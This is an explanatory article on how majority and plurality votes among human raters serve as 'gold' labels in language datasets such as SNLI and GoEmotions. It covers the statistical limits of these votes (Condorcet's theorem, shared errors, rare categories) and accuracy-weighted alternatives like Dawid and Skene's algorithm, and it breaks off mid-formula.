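# Majority and plurality labels as a stand-in for ground truth in language, and their limits for subjective and normative features

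## What it means to label language by vote

Researchers who study language with computers often need to know whether one sentence follows from another, a comment is angry, or a post is hateful. No instrument measures these properties, so researchers ask people. They usually ask several people about the same text and treat the most common answer as correct. AI models learn from these labels, and a model's reported accuracy is often just the rate at which it reproduces them.

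Labelling follows a fairly settled order, which Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) divide into six steps in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*: select the texts, define the phenomenon, write a labelling scheme with guidelines, have several people apply it, measure how far they agree, and merge their answers. Each text to be labelled is an item. The people who assign the labels are the raters (a language model can also do the job), and the written definitions and instructions they follow make up the codebook. Raters normally answer independently, so that any agreement is more likely to come from the text and the codebook than from discussion. An aggregation rule then combines each item's labels into one. Researchers call this label the ground truth and treat it as correct when they train or grade a model.

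Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) followed these steps on a large scale in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Each pair of caption and new sentence therefore started with its writer's label (entailment, neutral or contradiction). For about a tenth of the 570,000 pairs, four other workers also labelled the pair, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the "gold label". All five votes agreed on 58% of these pairs. On 2%, no label received three votes, so the team marked those pairs with a dash and left them out of training and testing. On nearly 7%, the gold label differed from the writer's label.

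Every pair in the test set had gone through this vote. One of the team's classifiers, a program that relied mostly on words and pairs of words, scored 78.2% on the test set, meaning it gave the answer with three or more votes on about 78 pairs in 100. How much this score shows about the program's ability to judge inference depends on what the votes had established.

### Plurality and majority

Bowman and colleagues asked for a majority label, one that more than half of the raters chose. A plurality label only has to be chosen by more raters than any other label, even if those raters are fewer than half. The two rules always give the same result with two options and an odd number of raters, but they can give different results with three options.

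Suppose ten raters read a comment under a news story. Four call it acceptable, three call it rude and three call it hateful. The plurality label is "acceptable", although six of the ten objected to the comment, because the objectors split their votes between two categories. If the codebook had offered a single category, "objectionable", in place of "rude" and "hateful", the same judgments would have produced a 6 to 4 majority against the comment. If it had asked only whether the comment was hateful, seven of the ten would have said no. The winning label depends on how the codebook divides the options as well as on what the raters thought of the text. Requiring a majority would leave the comment with no label. It would then probably be dropped from the data, as Bowman's 2% was, and the dataset would make the language look more settled than it is.

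*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a widely known dataset of about 58,000 Reddit comments, uses something close to a vote. Raters chose which of 27 emotions, or "neutral", the writer of each comment expressed, and they could pick several. Three raters labeled each comment, and if no two of them chose a label in common, two more raters labeled it. Before training their model, the team deleted every label that only one rater had picked and kept the 93% of comments that still had a label.

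Two votes are a majority when a comment has three raters but not when it has five, and the design makes two-vote labels likely with five. The two extra raters join only when the first three have no emotion in common, so no emotion has more than one vote at that point. An emotion can then get three votes only if both new raters choose it and one of the original raters did too. Otherwise, the comment gets a label with only two votes or no label.

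Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, quotes one such comment from the raw data: "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One rater chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third admiration, a fourth gratitude, and the fifth approval and desire. Only approval got two votes, so it became the comment's one consensus emotion, although three of the five raters had not chosen it.

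Demszky and colleagues then trained BERT, an early language model, on the filtered labels. It reached an average F1 of 0.46 on held-back comments (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds a wrong label or misses a right one). Kucharski held out the human raters one at a time, scored each against the consensus in the same way, and found that the model scored higher than 87% of them. But the model was trained to predict which emotions would collect two votes, while the raters reported what they saw in a comment and had no reason to guess how others would vote. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT recognizes emotions better than most people do. In Kucharski's view, the model learned, at best, the researchers' aggregation rule. Kucharski could make this comparison because the GoEmotions team released every rater's answers, including those for the roughly 4,000 comments without agreement.

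### Four things a label may record

The GoEmotions raters were told to identify the emotions expressed by the writer. The person who had been waiting since September presumably knew what they felt, but nobody asked them. So the label "approval" might be a claim about what the writer felt, what such words conventionally convey, or how a particular group of readers took them (the 82 raters were all native English speakers from India). The votes are the same under each interpretation, but different evidence would show the label to be wrong.

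Some labels record a fact that does not depend on the raters. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026), a study of how political groups read images, gives the status of a bill as an example of factual coding. A rater reads a news report and marks whether the bill it describes has passed. The answer can be checked against the legislature's records, and it would be the same even if every rater had marked the opposite. For labels like this, a vote among raters is a way to find out the fact, and under suitable conditions a good one.

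Other labels record the application of a written rule or a linguistic convention. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences that each report the sinking of a boat, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking; otherwise they are compatible. The wording doesn't settle which reading is right, so the dataset's designers have to pick a convention, and both choices have awkward results. If raters always assume that two sentences describe the same event, then a report that Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the Supreme Court contradicts a report that somebody had a sandwich for lunch. If they never assume this, contradictions almost vanish from the data. Bowman and colleagues tied each pair to one photographed scene, which reduced the problem without removing it. Once a convention is in place, a rater can misapply it, so there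 is a correct answer, though only relative to that convention.

A label may also record how a stated population of readers responds. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a statement that 40% of Arabic speakers consider offensive and 60% do not. That split is a fact about Arabic speakers, with no hidden correct answer behind it, and a single label of "not hate speech" omits the 40% who find the statement offensive. But this kind of label requires a named population and raters who resemble it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, point out that this takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, whereas most datasets have far fewer.

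The same paper contains a small experiment that separates readers' personal responses from the application of a rule. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group made the same decision with only a short definition. The table gives the average share of agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely.

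| What the raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Question about personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Question about criteria, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Question about criteria, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines increased agreement, but asking about "criteria" did not do so by itself. Raters with a short definition agreed as little as raters reporting their feelings, and they disagreed on much the same posts, which suggests they fell back on their own views. So a dataset whose codebook mentions criteria but barely states them may in practice be an opinion survey with a very small sample.

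Finally, a label may be a judgment about what ought to be the case, such as whether a headline is unfair to the person it names. Suppose nine out of ten raters call the headline fair. A critic can accept the count, and agree that the raters followed the codebook and represent the newspaper's readership, and still argue without contradiction that the headline is unfair. Röttger and colleagues take the terms "descriptive" and "prescriptive" from ethics, where descriptive work studies the moral judgments people make and prescriptive work considers how people should act. But in what they call prescriptive labelling, raters apply the one belief set out in the guidelines. The raters' consistency doesn't establish whether that belief is right.

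An everyday word can refer to several different properties. "Hateful" may mean that a post breaks a platform's policy, that many readers take it as an attack, or that it wrongs somebody. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets in the field had not addressed the issue, and so neither captured a range of beliefs in a usable form nor applied one belief consistently.

### How consensus labels came to be called gold

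*All that glitters* describes a gold standard in language processing as a hand-labelled dataset that researchers assume provides the ground truth. The practice of having several people label the same material and comparing their labels came largely from content analysis, a social-science method for sorting texts such as newspaper articles into categories. Carletta brought that method's statistics into computational linguistics in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996). Dialogue researchers had previously printed a few examples with their own interpretations and let readers judge their plausibility. Carletta wanted evidence that other people could make the same judgments from written instructions, and recommended the kappa statistic to measure their agreement.

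This tested reliability, or how far independent labelling gives the same result, but did not make the majority an authority. Carletta criticised an earlier study for scoring seven raters against their own majority opinion, since that brought in an expert "by the back door in assuming that the majority is always right". Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), also warned that agreement cannot guarantee validity, because two observers may share a prejudice.

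Crowdsourcing made labels cheaper. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) bought 21,690 labels for under $26 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks, and compared them with existing expert labels on five language tasks. The paper still treated the experts' labels as "gold" and tested the crowd's against them. In one task, raters chose which sense of the word "president" a passage used. The crowd's vote differed from the gold label on only one of 177 passages, by 9 to 1, and the crowd was right. The gold label had wrongly identified the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

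By 2015, when Bowman and colleagues published their dataset, a "gold" label was one that received three out of five votes, with no expert confirming it. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) used the same definition for a successor dataset and told users to exclude pairs without a three-vote consensus from standard evaluations. Sirotkina attributes the spread of majority voting more to convention than to necessity. The usual training formula expects one correct answer per item, but a one-line change lets it use the distribution of raters' answers instead. Labelling platforms had been built around single labels, and most projects followed that practice.

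Opposition to labelling by vote came from people who were labelling medical texts. *Crowd Truth* had already proposed keeping the crowd's varied answers as a new kind of ground truth. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, built on this idea to argue against seven "myths" of labelling, beginning with the belief that every item has one correct interpretation. In one of their examples, every rater marked the relation "treats" in a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but raters split over a sentence reporting that antibiotics were in short supply and that DDT was used against the insects carrying typhus. Aroyo and Welty treated the split as information about the sentence, which is indeed vague about whether antibiotics treat typhus. They kept a count of how many raters chose each relation, but discounted raters who consistently disagreed with everybody.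 Their general thesis that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative" goes well beyond what such examples can support.

Aroyo and Welty also distrusted detailed guidelines. One set of official instructions had raters treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos in the nation's capital counted as placing her in the capital. Aroyo and Welty thought that agreement produced this way only makes the scores look better. But it is the goal for someone who needs raters to apply a fixed rule, such as the content moderation team that Röttger and colleagues describe.

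Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) named the movement in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Weak perspectivism gathers many raters' labels but still reduces them to one, while strong perspectivism keeps all of them through training and evaluation. Basile and colleagues extended the proposal beyond matters of taste, noting that doctors grading ovarian cancer slides had agreed with a kappa of only 0.25. Researchers in the field also ran shared competitions on learning from disagreement in 2021 and 2023, and held a dedicated workshop in 2022. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes how such competitions compare a model's predicted spread of labels with the raters' actual spread, and uses the now common term "human label variation" for differences that need not be errors.

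*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling from 2020 to 2025, describes majority voting as still the standard way to resolve disagreement between raters, though it severely criticises the practice.

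## When the most common label is the correct one

Some labels record a fact that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, such as whether a bill has passed. For such labels, each rater is either right or wrong about each item, and a vote among raters is worth taking if it is right more often than a single rater. Accurate raters help, but the vote can still fail if they make the same mistakes or if one of the answers is rare.

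### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out the basic case in 1785. A group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. Every member has the same probability p of being right, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is. If the number of members, n, is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

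P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of members who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. The formula adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the group is right.

If five raters are each right 70% of the time, exactly three of them are right on 31% of items, exactly four on 36% and all five on 17%, so the majority is right on 84%. Three such raters would reach 78% and nine would reach 90%. Condorcet's theorem generalises this result to raters who are each right with probability p. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%, because the share of correct votes in a large group settles close to p.

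By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than a single rater when raters are usually wrong. If each rater is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right only 32% of the time, and a majority vote of nine only 27%.

With more than two options, the most common label can be correct even when each rater is right less than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a 2001 result by List and Goodin: if raters vote independently and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, a large enough group will almost certainly give the correct option the most votes. For example, if raters choose the correct label 40% of the time and each of two wrong labels 30% of the time, the theorem applies, but a small group gains little. With five raters and ties broken at random, the plurality label is right about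 45% of the time, compared with 40% for a single rater. If raters instead choose one of the wrong labels 45% of the time, adding raters makes the plurality label more likely to be wrong.

All of these results assume that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have one, but the assumption is harmless for a question like the status of a bill. The assumption that votes are independent is much harder to satisfy.

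### Errors that raters share

Raters usually work alone, so it is tempting to conclude that their votes are independent in Condorcet's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against this inference. People who never communicate may still rely on the same evidence, think in the same concepts or work in the same noisy room, and anything that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the others. Raters all read the same text and the same codebook. If a comment is sarcastic only in view of the photograph it was posted under, and the dataset leaves out the photograph, no rater can see the joke. (Language models that learned from similar text can share errors too.)

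Suppose, for example, that raters are 80% accurate on four fifths of the items and 30% accurate on the rest, which are misleading, so their average accuracy is 70%. Suppose also that their votes on any given item are independent. A majority of five is then right on 94% of the ordinary items but only 16% of the misleading ones, or 79% overall. Condorcet's formula gives 84% for raters who are 70% accurate on every item.

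Adding raters does little to close the gap. As the group grows, the majority gets nearly all the ordinary items right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. Accuracy peaks at 80.7% with 13 raters, then falls slightly, because the ordinary items have almost no room left to improve while accuracy on the misleading ones is still dropping. Condorcet's formula predicts 94% for 13 raters.

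Independence fails here because the researcher doesn't know which items are misleading, even though the votes on each item are independent. If one rater gets an item wrong, the item is more likely to be misleading, and the chance that the next rater is right drops from 70% to 57%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, which rarely hold together in real problems. Across the whole dataset, raters are right more than half the time, but their errors are correlated. If the researcher separates the two kinds of item, the votes within each kind are independent, but raters are right less than half the time on the misleading kind.

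Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that a label is correct. If five independent raters were 70% accurate on every item, about one unanimous label in 70 would be wrong. In the example with misleading items, about one in nine would be wrong. A researcher who keeps only unanimous items to get a clean test set may therefore keep many wrong labels. Past a certain point, the money for extra raters is better spent on finding out what the existing ones are missing, such as the photograph.

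### Fair rules and accurate rules

Condorcet took majority rule for granted and asked how well it would do. One can also start from properties that an aggregation rule ought to have and ask which rules have them. Kruger, Endriss and colleagues (2014), in *Axiomatic Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation*, did this with ideas from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. They assumed that each rater gives an item at most one label, and proved that plurality is the only rule that meets five conditions:

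- An item with at least one vote gets at least one label.
- An item's label depends only on the votes for that item.
- It makes no difference which rater cast which vote.
- The rule treats all categories alike, so swapping two categories in the votes swaps them in the result.
- If a category is winning, or sharing first place, and one more rater votes for it, it becomes the only winner.

Under the middle three conditions, a rule can use only the number of votes each category received for the item, and two categories with the same number must either both win or both lose. Suppose a rule declares "rude" the winner when it has three votes and "acceptable" has four. If "rude" gains one more vote, the last condition makes it the only winner. But the two categories now have four votes each, so "acceptable" must win too, which is a contradiction. If the gap is wider, adding votes one at a time leads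 to the same contradiction. For a single item with two categories, the result is a variant of May's theorem, an older defence of majority rule.

None of the five conditions depends on there being a correct answer, so plurality satisfies all five even when every rater misreads a sentence and the winning label is wrong. The theorem is a good reason to use plurality when the aim is to treat voters and options even-handedly, as in an election, but it is no reason to expect the winning label to be correct.

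Some of the conditions can even make labels less accurate. Endriss and Fernández point out in *Collective Annotation of Linguistic Resources* that fairness to raters is not a goal of labelling; treating raters alike makes sense when nothing is known about their expertise. They object more strongly to the condition that an item's label should depend only on its own votes. A rater who gives almost every item the same label provides little information by giving it once more, and detecting that habit requires looking at other items. Dropping this condition makes it possible to weight raters by their estimated accuracy, as Dawid and Skene did in 1979. Treating all categories alike can also reduce accuracy, even when every rater is equally good.

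### When one label is rare

Suppose there are two categories, A and B, and every rater has the same error rate r, below one half, on both. A fraction b of the items (the base rate) are truly A. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) worked out when a majority vote among an odd number of such raters is optimal, meaning that no other rule could get more labels right from the same votes, even one that used the exact values of r and b.

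The condition follows from Bayes' rule. Before anyone votes, the odds that an item is A are b to 1 − b. Each vote for A multiplies those odds by (1 − r)/r, and each vote for B divides them by the same amount. Opposing votes cancel out, so only the margin d between the two categories matters:

odds of A = b/(1 − b) × ((1 − r)/r)ᵈ

The best rule chooses A whenever these odds are above 1. Majority rule chooses A whenever d is at least 1. The two can only differ on close votes, so the case to check is a margin of one vote. With d = 1, the odds are above 1 if b(1 − r) is greater than r(1 − b), which simplifies to b > r. The same reasoning for B gives 1 − b > r. Majority voting is therefore optimal exactly when

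r < b < 1 − r.

Each category's share of the dataset must exceed the raters' error rate. If the dataset is evenly balanced, any error rate below 50% meets this condition. The condition does not depend on the number of raters, because the narrowest majority is one vote whether there are five raters or fifty-one.

The condition fails easily when researchers are looking for something rare. Suppose five raters check each of 1,000 chatbot outputs for a specific kind of harm, the disclosure of a private person's home address. The raters have a 20% error rate and 100 of the outputs really do disclose an address, so the base rate is 10%. On average, the votes would fall like this:

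| Votes for "address disclosed" | Outputs with an address | Outputs without one | Chance that an address is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 0 | 99% |
| 4 | 41 | 6 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 | 46 | 31% |
| 2 | 5 | 184 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 369 | under 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 295 | under 1% |

A 3–2 vote for disclosure is right only 31% of the time. The formula multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 4 for the one-vote margin, giving odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 4/13. A 3–2 vote against disclosure is right 97% of the time. Raters are as accurate on outputs with an address as on those without one, but outputs without one are so much more common that the small share mistaken for disclosures outnumbers the real disclosures that get the same 3–2 vote.

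The majority would flag 146 outputs, of which 52 are false alarms. This would distort any score that treats the majority label as ground truth. For example, a program that flagged exactly the 100 outputs that should be flagged would seem to have missed more than a third of the cases. Many harms are much rarer. At a base rate of 1%, even a 4–1 vote for disclosure would be right only 39% of the time.

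In the 10% case, requiring four votes out of five gives the fewest errors. Overall accuracy rises from 94% to 97% and false alarms fall from 52 to 6, but only 74 of the disclosures are caught, compared with the majority rule's 94. "Optimal" in this theorem means the fewest wrong labels in total, with a missed address counting the same as a false alarm. Someone who plans to have an expert review every flagged output may well prefer the majority rule, or even flag everything with at least two votes.

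Checking the condition takes care because mistaken votes make the rare category look more common than it is. In the example, 26% of all votes are for disclosure: 8 points come from correct votes on the real cases and 18 from mistakes on the rest. A researcher who took 26% as the base rate would wrongly conclude that majority voting was optimal, since 26% lies between 20% and 80%. If the error rate r is known, the researcher can recover the base rate by subtracting r from the share of votes and dividing by 1 − 2r, which gives 0.06/0.6, or 10%. Purificato and colleagues provide a test that uses estimates in a similar way. The test comes with a guarantee, but it is so strict that it often rejects majority voting when it is optimal.

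They also considered more than two categories. If wrong votes are spread evenly over the wrong options, voting remains optimal under far more imbalance between categories, because scattered mistakes rarely give any one wrong option the most votes. With ten categories and a 20% error rate, it is still optimal when one category is up to 36 times as common as another. This result doesn't apply when mistakes cluster on one tempting option, as real mistakes often do.

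Purificato and colleagues then compared majority voting with the best rule on existing datasets that had expert labels. They used the expert labels to measure the base rates and the raters' average error rates, and gave those figures to the best rule. One dataset has 500 sentences from film reviews with 20 votes per sentence, split almost evenly between positive and negative. The raters were right 64% of the time in both categories, so the condition holds. The two rules agreed on every sentence and matched the expert labels on 94.2% of them.

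The result was different on ZenCrowd, where raters judged whether a web page described the person or thing named in a news article. One answer was correct for 78.3% of the 2,040 items, and raters were right only 58% of the time on those items and 51% on the rest. Majority voting among five raters matched the experts on 74.0% of items, and the best rule matched them on 78.4%. If accuracy is the only aim, majority voting was worse than giving every item the common label, which would score 78.3%. With error rates like these, even five votes out of five for the rare category would leave it less likely than not, so the best rule is to ignore the raters.

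The theory fits a dataset of paired product descriptions less well. The reported figures are an 88–12 split and raters who were right 72% and 55% of the time. These figures don't meet the condition, yet both rules scored 90.5%. These checks are rough because the error rates are averages over 176 raters, who surely differed in skill.

### Crowd votes against expert labels

The table shows how often the most common label matched the expert key. Snow and colleagues compared crowd workers with experts on five tasks, three of which involved choosing between categories, with ten crowd labels for each item. *Empirical Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation*, by Qing, Endriss and colleagues, later made the same kind of comparison for two more tasks, also with ten labels per item.

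| Task | Items | Options | Match with expert key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kind of "president" a passage means | 177 | 3 | 99.4% |
| Which of two events came first | 462 | 2 | 94% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 2 | 89.7% |
| What type of question a speaker asked | 300 | 4 | 85.7% |
| Which sense of "among" a sentence uses | 150 | 3 | 81.3% |

(Snow's team broke ties at random, while Qing's counted them as mismatches.)

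On the entailment task, where raters decided whether one sentence follows from another, experts agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of pairs in different parts of the dataset, so the untrained crowd's 89.7% was not far behind. In Snow's two other tasks, workers gave numerical ratings, which the team averaged. For word-pair similarity, the averages of ten workers had a correlation of 0.95 with earlier published scores. For emotions in news headlines, it took four workers on average to match one expert, although for fear even ten were not enough.

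However, a single percentage can hide a pattern in the errors. Endriss and Fernández went back to the entailment data and found that 65 of the 800 items were tied, five votes to five. The vote's accuracy could range from 85.6% to 93.8% depending on how those ties were broken. Labelling every tied item "follows" gave 87.5%, and labelling them all "does not follow" gave 91.9%, so about 50 of the 65 were "does not follow" in the expert key. The key was split evenly between the two answers, but 57% of the workers' votes were for "follows". Because the workers chose "follows" too often, a tie was decent evidence for "does not follow".

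A clear majority contradicted the key on about 50 other pairs, but the key may be wrong on some of them. Other experts had independently labelled the same 800 pairs and agreed with the key on 95% of them, so experts disagreed on about 40.

The task on question types has the clearest example of an error that raters shared. Kruger and colleagues took 300 questions from transcribed telephone conversations and had 63 workers sort them into yes–no questions, "wh-" questions (who, what, where and so on), questions in the form of a statement, and rhetorical questions. The plurality label matched the expert key on every "wh-" question and 98% of the yes–no questions, but on only 42% of the rhetorical ones. In one example, a speaker asks how high taxes will be when their children are grown, and then adds, "That's the scary thing." This has the form of an ordinary question, and enough raters went by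 the form to make that the plurality label.

When the plurality label was "rhetorical", it was right 90% of the time, so the workers understood the word. But they missed most of the rhetorical questions. These made up only 15% of the data, so the misses had little effect on the overall score of 85.7%. Even so, the labels would be a badly misleading test of whether a model understands rhetorical questions, because a model that recognised all of them would disagree with the plurality label on more than half.

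More raters might not have helped much. Qing and colleagues repeatedly sampled three to nine random votes per item and found that accuracy improved most between three and five. They recommend at least five raters per item. The smaller gains beyond five are what one would expect if raters shared many of the remaining errors, but they don't prove it, because gains would eventually shrink even with independent raters.

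The data on "among" look much the same at first. The plurality label matched the key for 96% of the sentences labeled "in the midst of", but only 40% of those labeled "belonging to a larger set", the rarest sense in the key. But Qing and colleagues came to doubt the key, which a single lexicographer had made. One sentence describes things that float mostly underwater, like icebergs, and are therefore "incredibly difficult to see among the waves". The key assigns "among" the sense "belonging to a larger set" here, which would mean that the floating things are waves. The workers' reading seems better, but it was scored as an error.

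So a low match on a rare category may mean that either the raters or the expert overlooked something, and because the percentages look the same in both cases, someone has to read the sentences to find out which. Endriss and Fernández go further and doubt that linguistic tasks have a ground truth in the way that medical diagnosis does; the combined judgment of many speakers may be the closest one can get to a community's usage. That is plausible for the senses of "among", since a word means what its speakers use it to mean, but less plausible for the rhetorical questions, because the person on the telephone either wanted an answer or didn't.

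## Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy

A plain vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. In 1982 Nitzan and Paroush found the best alternative for questions with two answers. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, list what it assumes: raters make errors independently, both answers are equally common, and the researcher knows each rater's probability p of being right. Each vote then has the weight

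w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the rater is right. Independent odds multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time says that a bill has passed, and five raters who are each right 60% of the time say that it hasn't. The first rater's odds of being right are 9 to 1. The other five each have odds of 1.5 to 1, which multiply to about 7.6 to 1. A rater's weight is the natural logarithm of these odds, so "passed" is slightly ahead, with a weight of 2.20 against a total of 2.03 and a probability of 54%. A sixth rater with 60% accuracy who said that the bill hadn't passed would reverse the result. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the other answer. If one answer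 is rarer, the researcher can correct for its base rate, which a plain vote doesn't do, by adding the logarithm of its prior odds to its total.

Researchers rarely know these accuracies. They can estimate them by including test questions with known answers, but a rater who gets all three test questions right would have an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that no rule is best for every set of true accuracies. For cases where test data are scarce, they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This gives the 90% rater 0.4 and the five 60% raters 0.5 between them, so the five now outvote the 90% rater. This rule is safer when estimates are bad, but it can't take full advantage of one outstanding rater.

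Endriss and Fernández propose weighting rules that need no test questions. One reduces the weight of a rater's vote for a category that the rater uses unusually often. The weight is 1, plus the category's share of all votes, minus its share of that rater's votes. For example, if 60% of all votes in an entailment task are for "follows" and a rater chose it 90% of the time, that rater's votes would have a weight of 0.7 for "follows" and 1.3 for "does not follow". On the entailment data from Snow's team, this rule raised agreement with the expert labels from 89.7% to 91.5%. Another rule, which accepts the most lopsided votes first and drops raters who disagree with more than 15 of the accepted labels, reached 92.5%.

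### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

The standard method of estimating raters' accuracy without an answer key comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often each observer made mistakes in patient records when nobody had the true answers. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the answers and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then weights the observers by those error rates to re-estimate the answers, and repeats the two steps.

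Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal read 12 news reports and mark whether the bill in each one has passed.

| Reports | Ana | Ben | Cal | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| 6–8 | not passed | not passed | passed | not passed |
| 9–11 | not passed | passed | not passed | not passed |
| 12 | not passed | passed | passed | passed |

The algorithm starts from the majority labels, which make six bills "passed" and six "not passed". It then compares each rater with those labels to build a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true label. With two categories, two fractions per rater are enough:

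| Rater | Says "passed" when the label is "passed" | Says "passed" when the label is "not passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Ben | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Cal | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Next, it re-estimates the labels. For each possible label, it multiplies that label's share of the dataset by the probability that each rater would have answered as they did. For report 12, this gives:

- passed: 6/12 × 1/6 × 1 × 1 = 0.083
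- not passed: 6/12 × 1 × 3/6 × 3/6 = 0.125

"Not passed" now has a probability of 0.125/0.208, or 60%, even though it lost the vote. The other 11 labels stay the same. In the next round, the algorithm rebuilds the confusion matrices, counting report 12 as 60% "not passed" and 40% "passed". Ana now seems more accurate, while Ben and Cal seem more inclined to call failed bills "passed". The probability of "not passed" rises to 83%, then 93%, then 97%, and approaches 100% with further rounds.

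Ben and Cal each said "passed" for nine of the 12 reports, so a "passed" from either of them is weak evidence. A "not passed" from either is strong evidence, because they never seem to say it about a bill that passed. A single accuracy figure for each rater would not show this difference.

But nobody has checked the legislature's records. Ana may have misread report 12, in which case the algorithm has replaced a correct label with a wrong one. The algorithm's near-certain result rests on very little data, and accuracy estimates of exactly 0 or 1 make this problem worse. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) keep their estimates away from 0 and 1, because an estimate that reaches either value can get stuck there.

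Gao and Zhou also point out that, with two categories, the model fits the votes equally well if all the inferred labels are reversed and accurate raters are treated as inaccurate. They choose the solution in which raters are right more than half the time on average. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the same choice. The algorithm can therefore overrule the majority on particular items, but only by assuming that raters are mostly right.

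### Difficult items, spamming raters and the plain vote

Dawid and Skene's model gives a rater the same chance of error on every item with the same true label. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, also estimates how difficult each item is. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, give its formula, which in simpler notation is

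probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

where ease is always positive. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when ease is 1 and 62% of the time when it is 0.25. As items get harder, the figure approaches 50% but never falls below it. GLAD therefore has no way to represent an item that misleads most capable raters, such as a sarcastic comment without the photograph that explains the joke. The older test-theory models that Wullschleger and colleagues adapt subtract difficulty from ability, which allows accuracy to fall below one half.

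MACE (Hovy et al., 2013) accounts for raters who don't try. For each item, a rater either gives the true label or "spams" by answering out of personal habit. The model estimates how often each rater spams and what their habit is. This matters when one label is common. If 90% of posts aren't hateful, a rater who marks every post "not hateful" will be right 90% of the time, but habit explains those answers just as well as skill does. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a very similar model.

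Whether weighting raters beats a plain vote depends on the crowd. Gao and Zhou constructed a case in which most workers guess at random. In that case, the plain vote can keep making errors no matter how many workers join, while the error of Dawid and Skene's method shrinks exponentially. Gao and Zhou also found that the plain vote is more robust when Dawid and Skene's assumptions are wrong, as they would be if a rater judged tax bills accurately but guessed on other bills.

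Results on real data are also mixed. According to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), three benchmarking studies from 2013 and 2017 ranked Dawid and Skene's method among the best. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites other studies in which, with 10 to 20 raters of fairly high quality, a plain vote beat both that method and GLAD. Wullschleger and colleagues tested several models on six datasets with known answers and found their own more stable than most alternatives, though not always the most accurate.

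These results are less contradictory than they look. If all five raters are between 80% and 85% accurate, the correct weights never overturn a 3–2 vote, because two raters at 85% have a total weight of 3.5 and three at 80% have 4.2. In that case, weighting can change a label only when the accuracy estimates are wrong. Weighting can help much more when some raters are careful and others are guessing.

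### When a different reading looks like error

All these methods infer accuracy from some form of agreement. Meir, Amir and colleagues, in *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery for Rank Aggregation*, show why this can work. Suppose raters err independently on yes–no questions, and let μ be the average error rate. A rater with error rate f then disagrees with the others on an expected share of questions equal to

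μ + (1 − 2μ)f.

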